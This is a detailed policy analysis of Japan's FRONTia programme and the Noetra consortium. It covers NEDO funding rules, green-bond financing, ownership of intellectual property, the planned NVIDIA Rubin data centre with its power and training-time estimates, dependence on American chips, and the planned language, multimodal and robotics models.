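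A subsidy would also require Noetra's investors to contribute heavily. At GENIAC's rate for large firms, they would have to match 1 trillion yen from the government in full. Even at the two-thirds rate for smaller firms, they would have to contribute 500 billion. Few would pay that much for a model they had to share with their competitors.

Noetra has less reason to economise than a company that pays half the bill itself. NEDO tries to control spending with detailed rules on costs. It pays for machinery, building work, electricity, travel, rented computers and outside services. For most staff it uses an official table of pay rates, but for people above the top grade it can accept what the employer actually pays. This exception could help Noetra compete for scarce AI engineers.

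The rule on overheads is generous for a project with so much hardware. Large companies can normally add 10 per cent to their direct costs, including machinery, for general administration. If a single large company received the full 383.4 billion yen and did all the work itself, its overheads could reach about 35 billion yen (383.4 ÷ 11). The rules allow a lower rate, and NEDO has a good case for asking for one, because buying a processor for ten times the price does not require ten times as much administration.

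When a contractor rents computers from another company, NEDO accepts the price in the rental contract as the cost. If SoftBank supplied the computers at a high price, the public would pay it. In principle, Noetra must keep its payments to subcontractors and joint research partners below half the value of its contract. AIST faces a stricter rule, under which national research institutes generally cannot pass project money to private companies.

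### The link to green finance

FRONTia's money comes from a fund for energy policy. It reaches Noetra in four steps:

1. The government issues GX transition bonds, which it plans to repay with future income from carbon pricing, meaning charges on carbon emissions.
2. It uses them to finance spending from a special account for energy, which is separate from the general budget.
3. METI passes the money for FRONTia to NEDO as a grant.
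4. NEDO pays Noetra and AIST for the commissioned work.

The Finance Ministry describes the bonds and the account in its budget summary of December 2025. The full 387.3 billion yen is the largest item in METI's list of investments financed by the bonds. By comparison, the same initial budget includes 122 billion yen for developing new kinds of nuclear reactor.

It may seem odd to pay for a large AI model with climate money, because training one uses a lot of electricity. METI's case is that AI will save more energy in factories, transport and buildings. In its evaluation paper, it sets a goal of contributing to a cut of about 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in 2035. METI multiplies each sector's emissions in fiscal 2023 by the percentage that AI might save, using reports by the International Energy Agency:

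- Industry: 340 million tonnes × 9.6 per cent = 33 million tonnes.
- Transport: 190 million tonnes × 4.0 per cent = 8 million tonnes.
- Buildings: 310 million tonnes × 6.8 per cent = 21 million tonnes.

The calculation covers the use of AI in general and does not estimate how much of the saving would come from Noetra's model. Japan could still reach the goal with American software even if Noetra failed completely. To justify the use of green bonds, METI would need to compare factories that use Noetra's model with similar ones that use another model. METI wants the model's benchmarks to include "GX performance", but in April it had not decided what level to require.

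Under NEDO's rules, contractors that receive the funding must also set a target for the CO₂ the project will save, find a way to measure the saving, and give METI the results when it asks. Their boards must approve a plan for growth, for example by winning customers overseas. The contractors must also work on recruiting the people they need, for instance by raising pay.

Companies that emitted at least 200,000 tonnes of CO₂ in fiscal 2022 face stricter rules. For emissions up to fiscal 2025, they must set a reduction target for 2030 and have an outside party check their progress. A company that misses its target can buy carbon credits or publish its reasons. From fiscal 2026, these companies join a government-backed group, the GX Future League, and report their emissions there. Noetra did not exist in 2022, so it probably qualifies for the lighter rules, which require only some other effort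 to reduce emissions. None of these rules limits how much electricity the model may use.

### Who owns the results

Japan's Industrial Technology Enhancement Act has a rule similar to the US Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies keep inventions they make with federal research money. NEDO applies Japan's rule to the Exploratory Track but not to the Development Track, because it wants many Japanese companies to use the model as shared infrastructure and does not want one company to monopolise it.

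| Result | Development Track (Noetra) | Exploratory Track (AIST and partners) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Pass to NEDO | The researchers' organisations can keep them |
| Copyright in software and databases | Passes to NEDO | The researchers' organisations can keep it |
| Equipment costing 500,000 yen or more | Belongs to NEDO | Normally belongs to AIST or the university that buys it |

NEDO set out the details for the Development Track in special contract terms dated 15 May 2026. Noetra applies for a patent in its own name and tells NEDO within 60 days, or 90 for an application abroad. The right passes to NEDO free of charge after the patent office registers the patent and Noetra sends a further notice. NEDO covers the fees and pays the inventors a limited reward. Copyright passes sooner, when NEDO receives Noetra's notice that the work exists.

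The terms do not mention model weights, the most valuable thing that Noetra will make. Lawyers could argue about whether weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, count as a program, a database or neither. If they are neither, NEDO might have to claim them as know-how, which passes to NEDO only after it has discussed the matter with Noetra and specified the technical information it wants. One more sentence in the contract could have removed this doubt, though it may never lead to a dispute because Noetra has promised to release the weights in Japan.

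NEDO's rights are also limited to the results of the commissioned work, so Preferred Networks presumably keeps the tools it had already developed for its PLaMo models. If Noetra's engineers used those tools to prepare data or run the training, NEDO could own the new model but lack some of the software needed to train the next one.

Public ownership gives the government some protection against the failure of Noetra, the only developer it chose. If the company collapsed or its shareholders lost interest, NEDO could license the code to another developer, which would not have to start from nothing but would still need engineers who understood the code.

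Noetra can use its own inventions if NEDO grants it a licence. To get one, it has to show that its plan would benefit the economy and that it has the skill and money to carry it out. It can also ask for a reduced fee. The inventors' company, or another company that it names, can also apply for a priority licence, which is exclusive and normally lasts up to five years, or longer if the holder needs more time to recover its investment. The holder has to pay the patent costs and deal with anyone who infringes the right.

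Such exclusive licences could defeat the purpose of public ownership. Suppose Noetra invents a method that makes the model run well on a small computer inside a robot. With a priority licence, it could keep the method from other Japanese developers for five years, even though the public had paid for it. NEDO can refuse such a licence if it gives its reasons, so other developers' access depends on how strict its officials are.

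NEDO's special terms for the Exploratory Track have no clause on intellectual property, so the standard contract applies. NEDO says researchers there need freedom to be inventive and to put their results to use quickly. But the boundary between the tracks is difficult to apply to Daisuke Okanohara and Yoshihisa Ijiri, who work in both. If one of them finds a cheaper way to train the model, NEDO owns the idea if it came from the Development Track, but the researcher's organisation may own it if it came from the Exploratory Track.

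That gives the organisations a reason to assign their best ideas to the Exploratory Track. NEDO's model might then depend on somebody else's patent. Neither set of special terms requires Exploratory Track inventions used in the main model to be available to all of that model's users, a rule that would solve much of the problem.

NEDO will own the machines that Noetra buys with project money if they meet a price threshold of 500,000 yen and have a legal working life of at least a year. Any server for training AI costs far more than the threshold. NEDO and Noetra are to agree during the project on what happens to the machines afterwards. If Noetra rents computers instead, they remain the supplier's property, and the government has no machines to pass on when the programme ends.

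### Private money

It is unclear how much cash Noetra's 44 investors have put in. IDC calls their stakes modest, and the contract gives them little reason to invest heavily. Because NEDO owns most of the results and many of the engineers are on loan, Noetra's main assets are its licences, its customer relationships and what its permanent staff have learned. The investors probably expect to benefit more as early users of the model than from Noetra's profits.

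METI plans to measure private investment in 2026, 2028 and 2030, but in April it had no target for any of those years. It intends to count "related" investment by the organisations that carry out the project, but does not define "related". A loose definition could make almost any spending on AI look like a result of FRONTia.

SoftBank reportedly plans to invest 2 trillion yen in data centres, twice the expected public funding for FRONTia. This money is not part of Noetra's budget, so it would be misleading to add the two sums and describe a 3 trillion yen project. Noetra may use some of the data centres' capacity, but it would presumably pay for its share, and SoftBank can also rent capacity to other customers. The investment does make it more likely that enough computing will be available in Japan.

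Even 3 trillion yen would be small next to what the largest American developers spend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast in February 2026 that it would invest 175 to 185 billion dollars that year, mostly in servers and data centres. At about 159 yen to the dollar, FRONTia's expected five-year total is about 6.3 billion dollars, or less than two weeks of Alphabet's spending. Alphabet also uses its machines for search, video and cloud customers, so the gap in spending on AI models alone is smaller, but still far too large for Noetra to close. The company's best chance is to spend its money on industrial data and tasks that the American developers have neglected.

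## The computers the model is trained on

Noetra plans to start training its models on computers that other organisations already run in Japan. From June 2028, it expects to use a new data centre with about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. The new site would have more than enough computing power to train a single model of the size reported in the press, but it opens late in the programme, and one American company supplies almost everything inside it.

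### Other people's machines until 2028

In the launch statement Honda published, the partners say that "Japan-based providers" operate the first computers, but they don't name the providers or say how many chips Noetra will have.

SoftBank is the most likely supplier, since its chief executive promised at the launch to supply AI infrastructure. SoftBank (2025) announced in July that its AI computers had passed 10,000 GPUs in total, with a combined speed of 13.7 exaflops (13.7 billion billion arithmetic operations per second). More than 4,000 of those GPUs are from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the one before Rubin. In December 2025, the company started up another, liquid-cooled system for paying customers and its own Sarashina language models (SoftBank, 2025). In May 2026, it announced that it would open a GPU cloud service in October (SoftBank, 2026). Noetra may be using some of this equipment,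 but it would have to share it with SoftBank's other customers.

AIST's own supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 NVIDIA H200 GPUs, an older type than Blackwell. Researchers in the Exploratory Track can presumably use it, though they too would be sharing it.

Noetra's first model is due by March 2027 and its second during fiscal 2028, so the company will do most of the work on both before its own data centre opens.

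### The Rubin site

NVIDIA (2026) specifies 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 13,750 Vera CPUs and 140 megawatts of data centre capacity. The CPUs are general-purpose processors that prepare data and supply the GPUs with work. NVIDIA sells both in a rack called the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs with very fast links. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* puts the total at 382 racks. That many racks would hold 27,504 GPUs and 13,752 CPUs, so NVIDIA probably rounded its figures.

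The links matter because a large training run is one job spread over thousands of chips. Each group of GPUs processes its own batch of text or images and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. A slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, and a single failed part can stop the run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. NVIDIA is therefore also supplying the network between the racks, which it calls Spectrum-X.

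Neither company has disclosed a price. Tom's Hardware cites quotes of 5 to 7 million dollars a rack, so the 382 racks would cost 1.9 to 2.7 billion dollars, or roughly 300 to 430 billion yen at 159 yen to the dollar. FRONTia's entire first-year budget falls within that range. The building, cooling and storage would cost extra. The lower end seems more likely, because a buyer of so many racks may get a discount.

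This is a very large purchase by Japanese standards. IDC calculates that the programme's first-year funding equals more than half of Japan's 2025 market for AI infrastructure. But the order is modest for NVIDIA. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) contrasts it with Microsoft's plans for data centres with hundreds of thousands of Vera Rubin systems.

### Where it will be and who will run it

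The partners' English statement does not name a site. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?*, names SoftBank's data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, as the main location, citing SoftBank's own announcement. The Decoder's earlier report placed only some of the data processing there.

Sakai would make sense because the building used to be a Sharp factory for liquid-crystal panels, and a big factory already has much of the land and the grid connection that a data centre needs. SoftBank (2024) planned a capacity of more than 150 megawatts there, so Noetra's 140 megawatts would take nearly all of it unless SoftBank expanded the site. SoftBank's other large project is a data centre in Tomakomai, on the northern island of Hokkaido, which *Building for the AI Era* (SoftBank, 2026) describes as under construction. SoftBank has not connected it with Noetra.

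Ownership is also unsettled. NVIDIA says Noetra is establishing the data centre, and *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* says Noetra is building it. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* notes that this differs from the government buying the hardware itself, which affects who carries the risk. Under the contract terms, though, NEDO would own any servers that Noetra bought with project money. NEDO could therefore own the racks while SoftBank or another landlord owned the building.

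The operator could be Noetra, SoftBank or a contractor. Two weeks before the launch, *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) described the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely infrastructure partner. The suggestion is reasonable because Foxconn builds servers for NVIDIA and controls Sharp. However, neither Noetra nor NVIDIA mentioned Foxconn in their July announcements.

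### The electricity it needs

The site's capacity gives a rough idea of its power use:

- Power for each GPU: 140,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,500 = about 5.1 kilowatts.
- Energy in a year at full load: 140 megawatts × 8,760 hours = about 1.2 terawatt-hours.

The 5.1 kilowatts per GPU is much more than the chip itself draws, because it includes a share of the power for CPUs, network, storage and cooling, and perhaps spare capacity for later growth. The annual figure is an upper limit, because no data centre runs at full load all year. It is about what 300,000 Japanese households use, at 4,000 kilowatt-hours each a year.

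If Noetra paid 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large user in Japan, a year at full load would cost about 25 billion yen. If the programme's total is 1 trillion yen, that is around a sixth of what would be left for each later year. Noetra has not said who will supply the power or how. At the Japanese grid's average of about 0.42 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the site would cause roughly half a million tonnes of emissions a year. These emissions are fairly certain. They are small next to the 60 million tonnes that METI hopes AI in general will help to save, but it is unclear how much Noetra would contribute to that saving.

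The choice of supplier also affects the schedule. A new connection of this size can take years to arrange, which is another reason to put the racks in a former factory.

### Thirty times ABCI 3.0

IDC writes that the new site's theoretical performance in FP8 will be at least 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. FP8 is a number format that uses only eight bits per value, so chips calculate faster but less precisely. Developers increasingly use it for much of the arithmetic in training.

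NVIDIA's specifications for the two chips support the claim. An H200 can reach about 1.98 petaflops in FP8 and a Rubin GPU about 17.5 (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop):

- ABCI 3.0: 6,128 × 1.98 petaflops = about 12 exaflops.
- Noetra's site: 27,500 × 17.5 petaflops = about 481 exaflops.
- Ratio: 481 ÷ 12 = about 40.

The ratio falls to 20 if ABCI 3.0's speed is calculated with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the H200's advertised speed. Training seldom uses it, so 40 is the fairer figure. The newer chip accounts for about a factor of nine, and the rest comes from having four and a half times as many chips. A large gap is unsurprising because ABCI 3.0 opened in January 2025, more than three years before Noetra's site is due.

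### How long a training run would take

The rule of six operations per active parameter and token gives the size of the job. To turn it into days, one has to guess several things that Noetra has not published. The estimates below assume:

- A model with 1 trillion parameters in total. Hamamoto attributes this target to press reports, and notes that SoftBank's announcement contains no such figure.
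- Training data of 20 trillion tokens, somewhat more than Meta used for Llama 3.1.
- For the mixture-of-experts version, 50 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active out of 671 billion.
- A real speed of 30 per cent of the theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for each other.
- FP8 arithmetic on the Rubin chips, and sole use of all the machines.

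The last column uses SoftBank's July 2025 figure of 13.7 exaflops, which seems to be for 16-bit arithmetic. 16-bit arithmetic is slower than FP8 but more precise.

| Model | Operations | Time on the Rubin site | Time on SoftBank's 2025 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion active | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10 days | 11 months |
| Mixture-of-experts, 50 billion active | 6 × 10²⁴ | 12 hours | 17 days |

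The design of the model affects training time almost as much as the choice of computer. A dense model would need 20 times as much computing as the mixture-of-experts model, and would be nearly impossible to train on SoftBank's older machines in time to be useful. Noetra could train the mixture-of-experts model on the same machines within weeks, or in about 68 days with a quarter of them.

These figures are optimistic for the mixture-of-experts model. Its experts sit on different GPUs, so the router keeps sending tokens between chips, and the extra traffic could easily halve the speed. SoftBank's GPUs also come from several generations and would not all work well on one job. Even if training took twice as long, Noetra would need only weeks on the older machines and a day on the new ones.

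Memory should not be an obstacle either. Storing each parameter during training, along with the other numbers needed to update it, takes around 16 bytes, so a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 terabytes. One Rubin rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory on its GPUs, so a few racks could hold the model and its intermediate results. NVIDIA writes that the data centre will support trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands". Tom's Hardware reads this as a sign that the racks will go into service in stages, which fits these figures better than the reading that the announced site is too small for such models.

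For comparison, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The dense model would just pass that threshold, and the mixture-of-experts model would fall far short. Under the assumptions above, Noetra's site could perform 10²⁶ operations in eight days.

The final training run is only part of the work planned for the 27,500 GPUs. Engineers first train many smaller models to compare designs, and some large runs fail. Post-training can also take a lot of computing. NEDO also wants the model to generate synthetic data for other developers, and video adds far more tokens than text does. The greatest value of a larger site is probably that Noetra can try more ideas at once.

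Noetra will still have less computing power than the leading American companies. A company with ten times as many chips can test far more designs in the same month. Noetra should have enough computing power to train a very good model if it already knows how, but it will be able to run fewer experiments than its competitors to find out how.

### A site that opens two years in

Construction should take 14 months, which leaves the opening in an awkward place among the programme's deadlines:

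| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | Noetra's first model is due |
| April 2027 | Construction of the site starts |
| March 2028 | NEDO's first contract ends |
| June 2028 | The site opens |
| March 2029 | NEDO's interim target falls due |
| March 2031 | NEDO's final target falls due and the programme ends |

NEDO has to decide whether to sign a second contract about three months before the new computers start work. It will be able to judge models trained on the older machines, but it will have no evidence that Noetra can run a training job on 27,500 GPUs. By then the racks will probably be on order or delivered, so refusing would mean finding another use for them. The half-built data centre may therefore do more than the contract to make NEDO less likely to withdraw the funding. NEDO reserves the right to cut the money or stop the work after any annual review, so The Next Web's report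 that the first two years of funding are "locked" is too strong.

The timetable also fits badly with the budget. The large first-year sum is for the year ending in March 2027, but construction doesn't start until that April. NEDO will have to let Noetra pay for much of the hardware in advance, carry the money over, or leave much of it unspent.

Noetra will have at most ten months between the opening and the interim target. Engineers usually need weeks or months to find the faulty parts and bad connections in a new system of this size. If that takes three months, at most seven remain, which is plenty for the final training run but not enough to also work out the model's design on the new machines. A six-month construction delay would leave almost no time.

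It would be sensible to plan to meet the interim target without the site. The estimates suggest that Noetra could do this if it chooses a mixture-of-experts design and can rent several thousand recent GPUs. It would then use the Rubin machines to train an improved version and, over the following two years, the model that understands physical space. The unnamed providers of the first phase are therefore more important than their single mention in the launch statement implies.

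The chips will not be a new model when they arrive. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, reported that CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already had Vera Rubin racks running in July 2026, almost two years before Noetra's opening date. NVIDIA expects to release its next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Older chips still work well, and by then engineers elsewhere will have found many of their faults. But Noetra will need more electricity than a competitor with newer chips to do the same amount of computing. It could ask NVIDIA now for the right to switch to the newer generation.

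### Sovereignty on American chips

The Next Web makes the most direct criticism of the plan, arguing that Japan has handed "the entire stack to a single American vendor" and will own the models but rent the chips. Noetra actually plans to buy the chips, but owning a chip does not bring the ability to replace it. The criticism is awkward for NEDO, which says it is commissioning the work because of the effect that foreign trade controls could have on the market for general-purpose models and the cost of buying a considerable number of GPUs. It does not mention that the same kind of controls could cut off the supply of GPUs.

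How serious this is depends on which part of the system one has in mind:

| Part | Who controls it | If the United States stopped supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA, under US export rules | Undelivered chips would not arrive, but installed ones would keep running |
| System software | Mostly NVIDIA | Installed versions would keep working, without fixes or updates |
| Site and power | Noetra or a partner, under Japanese law | No direct effect |
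| Field data | The companies that record it | No direct effect |
| Model weights | Noetra and NEDO | Anyone with the file and a suitable computer could go on using it |

A factory that already held Noetra's weights could keep its robots running, unlike the customers who lost access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Noetra itself would be much more exposed, especially before the racks arrive. An American order blocking delivery in 2027 could leave Japan with a 140-megawatt building and no racks to put in it. After delivery, an order would do its damage more slowly. GPUs fail regularly in heavy use, so a site without spare parts would gradually lose computing capacity, and in a few years its remaining chips would be too old to train a competitive model.

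Software also ties the project to NVIDIA, though less visibly. Engineers write and tune their training code for NVIDIA's chips, using its programming system, CUDA, and libraries built on top of it. They can move a finished model to another maker's hardware with moderate effort, but moving the whole training process may take months. StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Japan Launch 27,500-GPU Vera Rubin AI Factory* gives NVIDIA's position that its tools are open and portable, so customers can run them wherever they like. This addresses worries about where the data goes, but customers will usually still be buying NVIDIA's chips.

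NVIDIA is also becoming a competitor. According to StorageReview, it has released Cosmos 3 Edge, a world model with 4 billion parameters that runs on a robot's own computer, and plans to sell a new module for such computers, the Jetson T3000, from early 2027. Japanese robot makers can therefore get the chips, the development tools and a usable model from one supplier years before Noetra finishes its own world model, and NVIDIA profits from the chips whichever model they choose.

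IDC places the arrangement between "full independence and outright subordination", since Japan gives up control over computing but seeks to keep its field data and the models made from it. IDC rejects both the praise for an "all-Japan" achievement and the complaint about a single vendor. It accepts that using NVIDIA's technology could deepen the dependence, but thinks the division of control matters less than whether Noetra can produce something that companies will use.

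That answer is good for the next few years, because a Japanese model that nobody wants would not make the country more independent, whatever chips it ran on. It is weaker in the longer term, because data and old weights are not enough to train the next model. The plan can therefore meet a goal of keeping factories running through a dispute with Washington, but not a goal of continuing to improve the model during one.

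AMD and Google also design advanced AI chips, and buying from them could get Noetra a better price. But both companies are American, so this would not protect Noetra from an export ban. Noetra could take cheaper precautions, such as buying spare parts early and writing its code so that it does not depend on one maker's chips. NEDO could require Noetra to show, with each release, that the weights also run on non-NVIDIA hardware.

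### The state of Japanese chips

Preferred Networks, whose chief executive leads Noetra's model development, designs its own AI processors under the name MN-Core. The MN-3 supercomputer, which uses them, came first in the Green500 ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers three times in 2020 and 2021. Preferred Networks lists AI chips among the technologies it brings to the Noetra project but has not said that Noetra will use its chips.

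Japanese-designed chips are not a realistic substitute for the Rubin order. Efficiency on a standard scientific test is weak evidence that a chip can train a large language model across thousands of chips, which also requires fast links and mature software. The best-known model trained on Japanese-designed processors is Fugaku-LLM, with 13 billion parameters. Preferred Networks has been working on a newer chip, the MN-Core L1000, but it is meant for running finished models instead of training them. The company also depends on others to manufacture its designs, and in 2024 it chose Samsung of South Korea to make a chip with an advanced 2-nanometre process. Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker with heavy government backing, aims to begin mass-producing 2-nanometre chips in 2027.

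Running finished models is a more promising starting point for Japanese chips than training them. A small model in a robot or factory computer needs only one or a few processors, and low power use matters more there than the ability to link thousands of chips. If Noetra's smaller models ran well on MN-Core, a factory could keep its robots working and even buy more during an American export ban. Training will depend on NVIDIA for longer. FugakuNEXT, the $740 million successor to Japan's national supercomputer, is a joint project of RIKEN, Fujitsu and NVIDIA and is not due until around 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

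## The models to be built and the data they need

Noetra plans to build three kinds of model in five years. The first works with language, the second adds images, video and sound, and the third is meant to model how physical things behave. Developers elsewhere have built many models like the first and quite a few like the second. The third needs records of force, friction and wear, which few people have collected on a large scale. Many of the existing records belong to companies that compete with each other.

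### Three models in five years

| Model | Due | Takes in | Puts out | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | In phases from fiscal 2026 | Text, especially Japanese | Text, such as answers and plans | The core of AI agents |
| Omni-modal model | By fiscal 2028 | Text, images, video and audio | Answers about all of these, and synthetic data | A base for companies' own models |
| "Real-world Native AI" | Fiscal 2030 | The same, plus space and physical properties | Predictions about real scenes | Robots, factories and vehicles |

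The reasoning model is the most familiar type. A maintenance engineer could give it a manual and type that the gripper on production line 3 keeps dropping brackets. The model would work out which checks to make first and, as part of an agent, retrieve the gripper's pressure log from another program. It could not see the line, so it would depend on the engineer's description.

The omni-modal model could take in pictures and sound directly. Models of this kind usually turn all their input into tokens. One component cuts a picture into small patches and converts each patch into the kind of numbers the model uses for words, and another does the same for short slices of sound. The model can then process the engineer's question, a photograph of the gripper and a recording of its motor as a single sequence. Video uses up tokens quickly. At plausible settings of 256 tokens a frame and two frames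 a second, one minute takes about 31,000 tokens, so two minutes would fill the roughly 64,000 tokens that PLaMo 3.0 Prime can handle at once.

NEDO wants this second model to understand video and, by March 2029, to supply synthetic data for training other companies' models. In the launch statement that Honda published, however, the partners mention only AI that can "understand and leverage" different kinds of data. According to GENIAC's report on the July workshop, Daisuke Okanohara plans both a "reasoning foundation model" and a "generative foundation model", and research on generating images is only starting. If the generative work fell behind, Noetra could still supply captions and written instructions, but robot developers would lack synthetic images and videos, which they need more than text.

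The partners are less definite about the third model. Noetra says it "plans to develop" the second model but "will pursue the realization of" the third. In its summary of the winning proposal, NEDO likewise expects the work to contribute to AI that can recognise, reproduce and predict the real world. METI adds that the model should accept and output physical data such as wear and heat. Given a picture of a bin and a temperature reading from the gripper's motor, for instance, it might predict that the motor will overheat before the bin is empty.

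METI expects developers to adapt the general model for particular industries, and companies to adapt those industry models for their own sites. The bracket factory would therefore normally use a model two steps removed from Noetra's, and the quality of that model would also depend on how well both adaptations were done.

### Catching up with the open models

Officials explained in February that METI's first aim is a model with the same basic performance as the open models Japanese companies commonly use. They did not name a model or a date, which gives Noetra a lot of freedom in interpreting the aim. If its model in March 2027 matched the open models of February 2026, it would meet one reading of the aim but be a year behind.

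NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発* describes a typical use of such models. Asilla, a Japanese security company, has about 8 million security-camera clips of unusual events. It plans to train two versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba, on captions and about 1.5 million question-and-answer pairs made from these clips. The 4-billion-parameter version is for monitoring live video on a local server, and the 27-billion-parameter version is for searching recordings in the cloud.

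Both versions are far smaller than the trillion-parameter model that the press expects from Noetra, so matching the models companies use may not require a very large one. Both can already handle images and video. A text-only model from Noetra could equal Qwen3.5 in Japanese and still be useless to Asilla, which would have to wait for the omni-modal model in fiscal 2028. By then, Alibaba and others will probably have released several newer generations.

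Asilla is also trying the cheaper approach that FRONTia must outperform, which is to add Japanese field data to a foreign model after pre-training. It plans to compare the result with existing models on three measures, including accuracy at real sites. A good result would suggest that a foreign base is enough for recognising events on camera. It would be weaker evidence that such a base is enough for robots, which also have to handle objects.

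### One trillion parameters

Press reports say the model will have 1 trillion parameters by fiscal 2028, but the government has not promised this. NEDO gave no parameter count in its basic plan or its call for proposals, METI gave none in its April slides, and the partners gave none in July. The figure is best treated as a plausible press estimate rather than a published commitment.

The trillion-parameter target probably comes from earlier projects. SoftBank's *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development* describes Hironobu Tamba's team as already working towards a language model of that size. Okanohara's company had also tried pre-training at that scale for NEDO. SoftBank planned to combine several 70-billion-parameter models with different strengths into a "team of specialists" and keep training the result. It could then use the large model to teach smaller ones.

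SoftBank's existing mixture-of-experts model gives an idea of how that would work. CodeNote's *Local LLM Development by Japanese Companies*, a survey on a developer's blog, puts Sarashina2-8x70B at about 460 billion parameters. Eight times 70 is 560, but the eight models share some of their parts. Assuming that each 70-billion-parameter model consists of one expert plus the shared parts:

- One expert: (460 − 70) ÷ 7 = about 56 billion parameters.
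- Shared parts: 70 − 56 = about 14 billion.
- Experts needed for 1 trillion in total: (1,000 − 14) ÷ 56 = about 18.
- Active parameters, if the router selects two experts: 14 + (2 × 56) = about 126 billion.

Chinese developers had already released open-weight models of this size in 2025, and theirs are much cheaper to run:

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
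| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Ling-1T | Ant Group | October 2025 | 1 trillion | About 50 billion |

A trillion-parameter model built to SoftBank's design would need about four times as much computation per token as Kimi K2, which has the same number of total parameters. Noetra could choose a different design, and it has good reason to use many small experts instead of a few large ones. With either design, a trillion-parameter model in fiscal 2028 would come about three years after Kimi K2 and would not set a technical record.

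A model's total size affects what hardware a user needs. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 15 of the H200 GPUs in AIST's supercomputer. Storing the weights at half a byte each would cut this to four GPUs, usually with some loss of quality. A large company could afford that. Larger models can also store more facts, which helps with rare parts and obscure manuals.

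However, size is a poor guide to quality, as Preferred Networks' 8-billion-parameter PLaMo 2 had already shown. NII trained its two LLM-jp-4 models on about 12 trillion tokens, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion, of which 3 billion are active. It reports that both scored above OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Japanese and English versions of MT-Bench. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and MT-Bench covers conversation, so these scores do not show that NII's models match today's best. Rakuten AI 3.0, which CodeNote lists as the largest open-weight Japanese model, has about 700 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as NII's larger model.

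The parameter count is even less useful for evaluating a robot model, because it does not show whether the training data included force measurements or whether the model can judge distance. Results on an agreed set of robot tasks would be far more informative.

### From the large model to a working robot

A robot needs several kinds of software besides the large model. The most important is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

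| Part | Takes in | Puts out | Likely supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundation model | Text, pictures, video, sound | Plans, labels and synthetic examples | Noetra or a foreign developer |
| VLA model | Camera picture, instruction, position of the arm | The next few movements | AIRoA or a robot company |
| World model | A scene and a proposed movement | The predicted next scene | NVIDIA now, Noetra later |
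| Motion controller | Movements and sensor readings | Commands to the motors, or a stop | The robot maker |

For the robot that picks mixed brackets out of a bin, the work might go like this:

1. An operator steers the arm by remote control and picks up 1,000 brackets. The computer records the pictures, the positions of the joints and the force on the gripper. At 20 seconds a pick, this takes about five and a half hours.
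2. The large model produces more examples from these recordings. It can change the lighting or add rust without changing the movement. If it moves the bracket in the picture, the software also has to calculate a new path for the arm.
3. Developers start from a model that already connects words with pictures. They show it a picture and an instruction, such as "pick up the L-shaped bracket", and adjust its weights until its movements are close to the operator's. They may then distil it into a smaller model that fits on the robot's computer.
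4. The VLA model proposes several grips, and the world model predicts what each would do. If one grip would make the other brackets slide, the software rejects it.
5. Engineers run the real arm slowly behind a guard. When it drops a bracket, the operator shows it a better grip, and the developers add both recordings to the training data.

In practice, developers repeat the last step many times. They can also use the world model to test the VLA model on thousands of simulated bins before the arm moves. According to NVIDIA (2026), its Japanese partners want world models mainly for this kind of testing. The company says developers can adapt its Cosmos 3 Edge model to a particular machine in about a day.

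Synthetic data is the weakest part of the plan. A generative model can easily produce a thousand images of oily brackets, but the images don't show how slippery the brackets are. If nobody has measured the friction, the synthetic data has to rely on an estimate, and the vision-language-action (VLA) model is then trained on that estimate as if it were a measurement. Synthetic data works well for teaching a robot to recognise the same bracket in bad light, but it cannot replace measurements of what happens when the gripper closes.

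World models have a similar weakness, which grows with time because the model bases each prediction on the one before. If each step puts the bracket 1 millimetre too far to the left, the error after 20 steps is 2 centimetres, enough to miss the part. Short predictions, restarted often from new pictures, are therefore safer than long ones.

Even a good robot may be too unreliable for a factory. An arm that attempts a pick every 10 seconds with a 95 per cent success rate would fail 18 times an hour. Somebody would have to stand beside it, which removes most of the saving. At 99.9 per cent, it would fail about once in three hours. Raising the success rate from 95 to 99.9 per cent often takes longer than building the first working version, because the remaining failures are rare and differ from one another.

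### What robots have managed so far

AIST has shown that developers can connect these parts with little data. *ロボット基盤モデルへの取組み* (2026), a set of slides by Yukiyasu Domae, the director of FRONTia's robotics research, describes how his colleagues trained an existing robot model, MT-ACT, on another 1,100 recordings, or about six hours of data. The resulting model followed spoken or written commands and linked vision, language and movement smoothly. Another group adjusted a navigation model, NoMaD, in a simulated building, and it handled changing scenes well. Both are promising research demonstrations, but neither shows that a robot can work a full shift in a factory.

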